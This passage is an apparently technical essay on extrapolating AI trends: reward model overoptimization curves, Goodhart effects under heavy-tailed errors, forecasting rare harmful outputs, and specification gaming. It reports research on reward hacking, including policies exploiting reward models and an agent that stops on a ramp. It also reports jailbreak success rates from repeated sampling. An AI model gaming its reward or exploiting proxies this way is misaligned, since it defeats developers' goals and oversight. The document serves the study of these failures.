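If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, growth becomes faster than exponential, as it did in Kremer's model of population and invention. METR compared such a hyperbolic curve with the horizon data up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better. It also rejected an S-shaped curve, because growth showed no sign of slowing and the ceiling of such a curve can't be determined from its early part. METR made these comparisons before the speed-up. In the 2026 assessment, it found no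 obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Growth that depends on new ideas could still slow if each idea becomes hard enough to find.

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI systems will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AIs.

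## Reward models under growing optimization

Having people grade every answer a language model produces during training would be too slow and expensive. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human preferences between pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. They then optimize the language model for the reward model's score, which is a proxy for what people would actually prefer.

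Reward models allow an unusually direct test of extrapolation from a proxy to its goal. Researchers can apply a little optimization pressure, fit a curve, then apply more pressure and see whether the curve still holds.

### An experiment with a measurable goal

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more preference judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its score, the gold reward, defined the goal. This gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The language model that wrote the answers, called the policy, had 1.2 billion parameters in most of the experiments.

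Two methods raised the proxy score. Best-of-n draws n answers to the same question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning trains the policy itself to produce high-scoring answers more often. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

These curves are averages over many questions, and results for single questions are erratic. One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the answer with the highest proxy score was a sponge (gold reward 0.48). With 100 draws it was a tornado (−0.34), and with 30,000 it was a pothole (0.55). The gold model gave the pothole a higher reward than the sponge, so it is clearly an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the gold reward and what people want.

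### Measuring optimization pressure

To put both methods on one scale, the researchers measured how far optimization had moved the policy from where it started. Let Q(x) be the probability that the original policy gives answer x, and P(x) the probability after optimization. The KL divergence is

KL = Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. OpenAI gives a helpful special case. If optimization amounts to discarding every answer outside some subset, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the subset's original probability. Ten nats is then equivalent to keeping about one answer in 22,000.

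For best-of-n there is a simple formula:

1. Let u be the share of the original policy's answers that have a lower proxy score than a given answer. For a single random draw, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
2. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Its probability density is therefore n·u^(n−1), compared with 1 for a single draw.
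3. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over best-of-n answers, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u.
4. That average is −1/n, so KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the formula is exact only under certain conditions and otherwise gives an upper limit. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with the exact divergence for small sets of answers. The error matters mainly for questions with few possible answers. For example, best-of-n sampling cannot move a policy with ten equally likely answers more than log 10, or 2.3 nats, however large n becomes.

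### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues wrote their formulas in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. With the gold reward R set to zero for the original policy, they found

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. A larger α makes the gold reward rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it bend down sooner.

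The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). All of the gain is gone at d = α/β, twice as far out. The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β·log d. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. The two shapes are similar near the peak but very different beyond it:

| Distance d as a multiple of the peak's | Best-of-n, gold reward as % of peak | Reinforcement learning, gold reward as % of peak |
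|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 85 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 75 | 89 |
| 2 | 0 | 61 |
| 3 | −300 | −30 |

The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite. A version with log(1 + d) avoids this problem, but the researchers rejected it because it extrapolated much worse. They therefore chose their formula after seeing the data from heavy optimization, so its good fit there is not an advance prediction.

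Both constants for best-of-n changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. Larger reward models had a smaller β. For reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across sizes while β fell as size increased. Someone planning a new reward model could use these trends to estimate how high the gold reward would go. The trends cover three orders of magnitude in size, but the researchers had dropped two even smaller reward models that did little better than chance and did not fit the trends.

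Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. When the researchers plotted the gold reward against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A curve fitted to one method therefore doesn't show how much KL the other can safely use.

### From 1,000 draws to 60,000

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran an experiment with n up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the gold reward accurately. Such advance predictions about a proxy and its goal are rare.

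How far the prediction reached depends on the choice of axis:

| Measure | Highest value when they chose the formula | Highest value in the test | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws, n | 1,000 | 60,000 | 60-fold |
| KL divergence, in nats | 5.9 | 10.0 | 1.7-fold |
| Its square root, d | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.3-fold |

The formula uses d, so the last row is the fairest measure of how far the extrapolation went. It reached 30% beyond the data in d, or about 0.11 orders of magnitude. By contrast, the 1960 population forecast looked short in calendar years but was very long on its formula's own axis.

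The number of draws still matters because it determines how much compute is needed. Best-of-n can't go much further than this test, since reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion draws per question. Reinforcement learning can go further, but it follows a different curve.

Early data can give little sign of a later decline. Suppose, hypothetically, that the true curve is R = d(1 − 0.1d). At d = 0.5, which is slightly more pressure than best-of-2, the gold reward is 0.475, while a straight line with the same initial slope gives 0.5. Noisy measurements could easily miss that 5% difference. But the gold reward peaks at d = 5, where it is half of what the straight line predicts, and by d = 10 the whole gain has disappeared.

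The real data stopped at d = 2.4 when the researchers chose their formula. At that value, the bend in this example causes a 24% reduction. If their curves were at all similar, they were extrapolating a bend they could already see, which is much easier than predicting one from data that still look straight.

### Why the gain starts as a square root

When d is small, both fitted curves are close to a straight line in d, so the gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had reported a similar line for the score from a trained preference model. It also included a guess that the line might be an upper limit on reward. For a small change in the policy, reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, while KL changes in proportion to its square. This explains why the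 relationship starts out linear, but not how far it stays linear.

Mroueh proved such a limit for any reward whose extreme values are at least as rare as those of a bell curve. Since the limit depends only on the original policy's rewards and the KL divergence, no training algorithm can exceed it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data to this picture. In their model, optimizing a policy is like picking from a set of random numbers. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the answers suit any given question. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and may move the policy by at most K nats. The average gain in gold reward is then at most

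σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives one limit from K and another from M:

1. The original policy picks answers without regard to their gold reward. Let g be the difference between an answer's reward and the average. Under the original policy, the average of e^(tg) is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for any positive t, by a standard property of the bell curve.
2. A general inequality states that the average of any quantity f after optimization is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f before optimization. Setting f = tg gives t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.
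3. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).
4. The M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the question. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other answer, so picking one of the others brings no expected gain. The gain therefore can't exceed what the developer would get by always finding the best of the compared answers that suit the question.
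5. The same algebra, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, shows that this best answer is at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)) above the average.

Developers can get within a factor of about √2 of this limit when K and the amount of data are both large. With M comparisons, they can compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which ranks those answers completely. They can then draw about e^K of the answers that suit the question and choose the highest-ranked one.

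Extra data raises the limit slowly because of the logarithm. If every answer suited every question, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, a 37% increase for 500 times the data. The formula also implies that developers should let K grow with the logarithm of M. Moving the policy beyond that point brings no extra gain.

### Testing the effect of more data

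Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws, averaged over 128 new questions.

The peak gold reward grew very slowly with the amount of data, M, as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak. A line in log M accounted for 99.0%, one in √M for 80.3%, and one in M for 57.1%.

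The data thus rule out fast growth but barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over the range tested. Over the whole experiment, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the larger proxies, √(log M) did predict significantly better, but log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy when random noise changed about a third of the preference labels.

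The actual gold rewards also didn't follow a bell curve. The distributions plotted for four of the questions all had longer tails on the low side. The experiments used no human preferences, and they imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled answers instead of training a policy.

A bigger difficulty is that the test questions were new, so no proxy had been trained on a comparison involving any of their answers. According to the fourth step of the proof, choosing among such answers should bring no gain. The proxies did well anyway, presumably because they had learned general features of good answers. The theory allows for this only loosely, through p. The experiments therefore support the predicted shape of the curve better than they support the proposed mechanism.

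### Why the gold reward falls

The theory explains why the gold reward rises and then levels off, but not why it declines. To show that the limit is achievable, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy, the best estimate of each answer's gold reward given the comparisons. Choosing the answer with the highest estimate can't lower the expected gold reward, however large K is. The reward models that developers train are less reliable than this proxy.

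Regressional failure, which comes from random error in the proxy, doesn't explain the decline either, at least in the simplest case. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the gold reward X plus an independent error Z, both following bell curves. When the proxy score is x, the expected gold reward is

E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the error's variance is a third of the gold reward's, each extra point of proxy score brings three quarters of a point of gold reward. The fraction is always positive, so the gold reward never falls as the proxy rises. Nearly the same formula holds for errors of any shape if they stay within narrow enough limits.

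So either the errors violate these assumptions, as the heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) do, or another kind of failure is involved. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal failure, in which the policy produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data as optimization proceeds. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model would keep rewarding length after extra length stopped helping.

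On this account, regressional failure reduces α and extremal failure produces most of β. This fits the finding that β is smaller for larger reward models, since they should score unfamiliar answers more accurately. But the researchers inferred this explanation from the shape of the curves and did not measure the two kinds of failure separately.

Mroueh derives a decline in the gold reward by assuming that the proxy overestimates it by more and more as the policy moves away from its starting point. If the overestimate is δ times the KL divergence, the upper bound on the gold reward becomes roughly d(σ√2 − δd). This has the same form as the best-of-n curve, although Mroueh derived it for reinforcement learning. But the assumption builds in the decline, so the derivation does not show what determines δ or whether it stays constant.

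A proxy can also be wrong without causing any decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n works as well as it would with the gold reward.

### Can the curve turn more than once?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that would make extrapolation much easier. According to the theorem, the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can only rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

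The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but a simple example contradicts it. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for those in the top 0.001%, and 0 for all others. Its average rises from 0.40 for a single draw to 0.56 for best-of-5, falls to 0.01 for best-of-1,000, and rises again to almost 1 for best-of-1,000,000, so the curve changes direction twice.

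The theorem holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Someone with data only up to n = 1,000 could not check this condition, because the top 0.001% of answers would rarely appear. A curve that has changed direction once could therefore do so again.

### Other training methods

Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization, train a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three such methods on policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The policies summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged whether each summary beat an existing one. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Policies with the loosest limit on this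 divergence often peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

The formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, which has essentially the best-of-n shape, fit them about equally well. Someone extrapolating from these data has no good reason to prefer one of these two formulas over the other, even though their predictions differ widely at three times the peak distance.

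Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example in which a policy can give three answers, A, B and C. The training data contain one judgment that A is better than B and another that B is better than A. Any policy that treats A and B equally fits these data as well as possible, including one that always answers C, which nobody has judged. Real preference data likewise cover a tiny share of possible answers, so a policy can fit them well while giving substantial probability to answers that nobody has judged.

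Several teams have found the same rise and fall with other models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the original experiment with openly available models and added a condition in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. They ran best-of-n up to 12,500 draws, or about 8.4 nats. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports a similar curve for reinforcement learning with another family of models.

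Coste and colleagues also changed the curve by training five reward models that differed only in their random starting points and data order, then giving each answer the lowest of its five scores. With this combined proxy, the gold reward under best-of-n did not decline up to 8.4 nats, the limit of their tests. Reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty to prevent the decline. A forecast based on single reward models would have been too pessimistic here, though the gold reward might still decline under best-of-n beyond that limit.

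The pattern also occurs with proxies other than learned reward models. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy was a score based on written grading criteria, and the gold score came from a different set of test questions. On medical questions, the two rose together until about training step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy then climbed to 72% while the gold score fell, leaving the policy worse at step 600 than at step 240.

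Developers can also replace the proxy before it fails, by collecting new judgments on the policy's latest answers and training a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated what their formula for reinforcement learning implies if developers cover a distance d in k equal rounds. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β·log(d/k)), so the total is

R = d(α − β·log d + β·log k).

The peak is then k times as far away. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds. The researchers did not test it, and they expected it to fail if the rounds became too short.

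### Larger and more capable policies

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, though one might expect a larger policy to exploit a reward model's weaknesses sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also about the same. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it was better to begin with. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, as the researchers acknowledge.

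In the direct alignment experiments, larger policies were less prone to overoptimization. The smallest got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with one of the three methods. But in direct alignment the policy is also its own reward model, so this result may simply reflect the benefit of a larger reward model.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that larger policies can peak earlier. They trained policies to write stories, with language models comparing pairs of stories as judges. When the judge reasoned before judging, policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when the records ended, after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130.

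This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier finding, because Raychev and colleagues counted training steps instead of KL. Larger policies may have reached the same KL in fewer steps. But a developer who used the small policies to decide how long to train the large one would have trained it far past its peak.

The same study shows that a proxy with higher accuracy at low optimization pressure can still train a worse policy. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight comparisons. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. Comparing two checkpoints of a single judge avoids this problem. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% at step 250 to 82.3% at step 300, but the step-250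 checkpoint trained a better policy.

The gold ratings in this study need caution too. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy at its peak began with the same line. Across two of the comparisons, a different judge preferred the stories from the higher-rated kind of training in only 42 of 80 cases.

According to Gao and colleagues, none of the policies in the 2022 experiments was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. The fitted curves therefore include no adversarial failure, and the researchers warn that the scaling laws may break down once policies are capable of such manipulation. The successful forecast to 60,000 draws was for the same policy, with only the number of answers the proxy could choose from varied. A more capable policy could fail abruptly in a way that a curve fitted to weaker policies would not predict.

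## Rare failures and the tails of distributions

Best-of-60,000 sampling keeps only the highest-scoring answer, and a company that serves billions of requests has to worry about the worst reply. Researchers usually have much smaller samples, whose values mostly fall near the middle of the distribution. How much these samples reveal about the extremes depends on how quickly values become rarer in the distribution's tail.

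Small tests can miss rare failures almost entirely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with safety training. The model complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave one answer to each, choosing the most likely token at every step. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

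### Forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used small tests to forecast the worst results in much larger ones. Each query has some probability p of producing an unwanted behaviour, even if a single try gives an acceptable answer. They forecast the highest p among n queries as follows:

1. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
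2. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in samples, shows that the tails of many different distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, in which the share of queries scoring above ψ falls exponentially once ψ is high enough. The logarithm of that share is then a straight line, b − aψ, where a is positive.
3. Fit this line to the ten highest scores in the small test.
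4. Among n queries, expect about one to score above the level that a share 1/n exceeds. Setting −log n = b − aψ gives ψ = (log n + b)/a, so the highest score rises steadily with log n.
5. Convert back to probabilities. Since −log p = e^(−ψ), it is proportional to n^(−1/a), which is a power law in the number of queries.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Here −log p has fallen by a third, so it should fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase in n. The worst of 10,000 queries would have a p of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

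To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 kinds of dangerous chemical or biological information. They fitted the line using 100 to 1,000 requests and forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing, they mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any answers.

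Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If those last two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

A normal curve fitted to all the scores had a larger average error, 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. The gap in error was wider when the researchers forecast how many queries would exceed a high probability that none had reached in the test, with the tail method off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the normal curve by 3.3 to 4.0. Forecasts based on the ten most extreme queries were more accurate because a curve fitted to the whole sample mostly describes the middle.

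Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating across six orders of magnitude, twice as many as in the longest test by Jones and colleagues. They nevertheless suggest that forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation.

The method also assumes that the later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. The experiments guaranteed this, because the same model wrote all the requests from the same instructions. Real users change what they ask, and attackers adapt to the answers they get. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to make it more effective, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

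They also successfully forecast the worst result among unseen queries, but this was an easier test. They randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so most of the "unseen" queries were new wordings of requests already in the fitted set. The unseen set was also only 2.3 times as large as the fitted set.

### Power laws from repeated attempts

When a language model makes k attempts at every problem in a set, the share it still hasn't solved often falls as a power law in k. This is surprising, because the chance of failing k times on a single problem is (1 − p)^k, where p is now the chance of solving it in one attempt. That chance falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show that the power law comes from how p varies between problems:

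1. When p is small, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk). After many attempts, nearly all the remaining failures are on problems with very small p, so only the density of p near zero matters.
2. Suppose this density is C·p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. The average failure rate is then approximately the integral of C·p^(b−1)·e^(−pk) over p.
3. Substitute u = pk. Then p^(b−1) becomes u^(b−1)/k^(b−1), and dp becomes du/k. The integral becomes C·k^(−b) times the integral of u^(b−1)·e^(−u) over u.
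4. For large k, the remaining integral is effectively a constant. The average failure rate therefore falls as k^(−b).

If p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, b is 1, and ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many failures. If more problems have a p near zero, so that b is 0.3, the same reduction takes about 2,150 times as many attempts.

Conversely, under mild conditions, the failure rate can follow a power law only if the density has this form near zero. This explains an exception in earlier data on repeated attempts to get models to answer 159 harmful prompts. Attempts on Llama 3 8B succeeded on every prompt within the permitted number of tries. Too few prompts had a p near zero, so the failure rate fell faster than a power law.

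The power law can't continue forever for a fixed set of problems, because the set has a hardest one. Once that problem accounts for most of the failures, the average falls exponentially too, or stops falling if the model can never solve it.

Knowing the mechanism improves forecasts. In tests on synthetic data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated b from the distribution of p, and their error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the failure rates. But 1,000 attempts are too few to distinguish a p of one in 10,000 from one in a million, so forecasters still have to assume the distribution's shape near zero.

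### A proxy with rare large errors

Suppose a proxy is the sum of the goal and an independent error, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected goal is then half the proxy, so best-of-n raises the goal by about 1.8 standard deviations at n = 100, 2.7 at 10,000 and 3.4 at 1,000,000. Someone who measured the gain at low n could extrapolate it well.

Now replace one error in 1,000, at random, with an error from a heavy tail. These replacements are all at least 10, and they exceed any larger x with probability (10/x)³. A sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none of them, so it usually looks just like a sample with normal errors. Even the true correlation between proxy and goal changes little, from 0.71 to 0.66. The expected goal gains, however, are very different. The last column shows what happens if the rare errors are all exactly 10:

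| n | Normal errors | Rare heavy-tailed errors | Rare errors of exactly 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.04 | 3.2 |

At n = 10,000 there are about ten rare errors, and one of them almost always wins. If they are all the same size, the winner is the one with the highest goal value, so the gain recovers as n grows. If their sizes have a heavy tail, the winner is usually the one with the largest error.

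This happens because a heavy tail is nearly flat far from the centre. An answer with a goal value of 0 needs an error above 101 to reach a proxy score of 101, while an answer with a goal value of 1 needs an error above 100. Errors above 100 are only 3% more common than errors above 101, so selection barely favours the better answer. But with normal errors, a score of 10 is billions of times more likely to come from a goal value of 5 and an error of 5 than from a goal value of 0 and an error of 10.

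*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) states the general rule: optimize cautiously if the error has a heavy tail and freely if it has a light one. A technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proves that the expected goal returns to its original average as the threshold on the proxy rises. The proof assumes that the goal and error are independent and that the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's. It divides the cases that pass a high threshold t by their goal value:

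- Very low goal values need errors even larger than t, which are too rare to matter.
- Goal values close to t are rare because the goal's tail is much lighter.
- Values in between need both a high goal and a large error, which is less likely than one enormous error.
- Ordinary goal values make up almost everything that remains. The error's tail is so flat there that selection hardly changes their distribution.

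*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a borderline case in which the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, so they become rarer by the same factor with each extra unit of size. Past a certain threshold, further selection does not change the expected value of the goal.

They also give a rough rule for power-law errors. If the proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of cases may be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. This rule can be far too strict. It would rule out any selection in the example with rare heavy-tailed errors, yet best-of-100 does almost as well there as with normal errors. When the proxy fails depends on how rare the large errors are as well as on the correlation.

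### Heavy tails under a KL limit

Developers often limit the KL divergence during training, hoping to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso prove that this can fail completely. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail and a finite average under the original policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof constructs them:

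1. Choose a high reward t and a constant c. Increase the total probability of answers with rewards above t to c/t, scaling them all up equally.
2. These answers have rewards of at least t, so the change raises the average reward by about c or more.
3. Let S(t) be the original probability of a reward above t. For large t, the KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/S(t)).
4. With a heavy tail, log(1/S(t)) grows more slowly than t. The divergence therefore approaches zero as t rises, while the gain in reward remains.

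Suppose rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 to one in 1,000 adds 1.5 to the average and produces a KL divergence of 0.013 nats from the original distribution. Giving the same probability to rewards above a million adds 1,500, with a divergence of 0.034 nats. The divergence needed to raise the average by a fixed amount therefore approaches zero as t grows. With an exponential tail it doesn't, because log(1/S(t)), where S(t) is the probability that a reward exceeds t, grows in proportion to t.

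The goal need not improve at all. If the goal has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the original policy must have almost the same average value of the goal. This part of the argument requires the reward to depend only on the finished text, as it usually does for language models, but it doesn't require the goal and error to be independent.

But the theorem only shows that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and his coauthors think that if the developer subtracts a fixed penalty for each nat of KL divergence, it is more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence will both keep growing, and the goal may grow with them. They also prove that if the errors are independent and light-tailed and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the goal without limit.

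### The tails of real reward models

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also tested two openly available reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the rewards from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, were roughly normal. Its rewards for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The best text found in a search for unusually high rewards was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

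These results suggest that the errors have light tails too, at least for ordinary text. However, 16,000 samples would probably miss errors that occur once in 100,000 answers, and the search covered a tiny share of possible texts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, found that the distribution of scores near the top also varies widely between prompts, so a test on one set of prompts may be a poor guide to another. (They use "heavy tail" differently, to mean that many answers score close to a fixed maximum.)

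Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising their magnitudes to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping their signs. This preserves the ranking of answers, so it would not change which answer best-of-n picks, but it does change reinforcement learning, which depends on the average score. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed. It levelled off under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily.

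Raising scores to a power also makes the highest ones much larger relative to the fixed penalty, so the tail may not be the only cause of the collapse. A second experiment avoided this problem by leaving the scores untransformed. The policy learned to exploit a reward model by producing token sequences, sometimes nonsense, that received abnormally high scores. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward again rose and then fell.

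### Can noise alone do harm?

*Constructing Goodhart* argues that optimizing a noisy proxy for a goal still helps under a wide range of assumptions. If the noise is unrelated to the goal and stays roughly constant in size, the options that score highest on the proxy tend to have both high noise and high goal values. Heavy-tailed errors violate the second condition, but if they are independent of the goal, selecting on the proxy is still no worse than choosing at random.

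The proof in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* considers each value of the error separately. For any given value, a case passes the threshold only if its goal exceeds some level, and the average of the goals above any level is at least the overall average. Since this holds for every value, it also holds on average. With independent heavy-tailed errors, best-of-1,000,000 therefore wastes nearly all its draws but does not lower the goal on average.

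*Constructing Goodhart* attributes the harm to trade-offs instead. A nail factory that tries to make as many nails as possible can buy better machines, which also serves the real goal, or use smaller moulds, which eventually makes the nails useless. The number of nails works as a proxy until the factory runs out of improvements without drawbacks.

A reader's example in the discussion, as corrected by the post's author, shows this precisely. Let the goal be x + y and the proxy x, where x² + y² can be at most, say, 2. Inside this circle, raising x always helps. On the boundary, x can rise only if y changes too. Moving from x = y = 1 to the largest possible x, about 1.41, reduces y to 0 and lowers the goal from 2 to about 1.41. The failure appears only at the edge, as in Garrabrant's toy example.

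Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and error are independent. If the two are jointly normal, the expected goal changes by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for each unit increase in the proxy, where a and b are the variances of the goal and error and c is their covariance. This slope is the same at every level of the proxy, so a proxy that does harm under heavy optimization would already do harm under light optimization, where a small trial could reveal it.

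With heavy-tailed errors, dependence between the error and the goal can be much worse. In the other example, the goal is never below 0 and averages 1, and large errors are more common when the goal is low. As the proxy rises, the expected goal falls toward 0, the worst possible value. For one choice of constants, the goal averages 0.01 among cases with errors more than ten times the minimum error.

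Dependence between a reward model's error and an answer's true quality may also explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, even though open reward models appear to have light tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that answers with large errors may have features that make them worse by the true standard. It also suggests that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

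With best-of-n, developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by judging a few winners at the n they plan to use. In the example with rare heavy-tailed errors, 30 winners of best-of-10,000 would average about 0.2 on the goal, instead of the 2.7 expected with normal errors. The sampling error would be about 0.2, so the failure would be obvious. The check would take 300,000 draws but only 30 judgments of the goal.

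## Sudden failures when the optimizer becomes more capable

Judging a few of the top-scoring options by hand tests only the model that produced them. A more capable model may find options that the earlier one never produced. Performance on the true goal can then drop abruptly, instead of following the smooth rise and fall that Gao and colleagues fitted for reward models.

### The car that stopped merging

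Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained reinforcement learning agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They chose a true reward to represent the goal in each simulation and wrote nine flawed proxies in total. They trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true rewards. They measured capability mainly by the number of parameters in an agent's network, which they varied by two to four orders of magnitude.

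For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at some network size, while the proxy reward jumped. Pan and colleagues call these sudden shifts phase transitions, a physics term for abrupt changes such as freezing.

In one case, the agent drives cars that must merge from a ramp onto a highway, among other cars that imitate human drivers. The goal includes a short average commute, but the proxy rewards high average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, but larger networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge.

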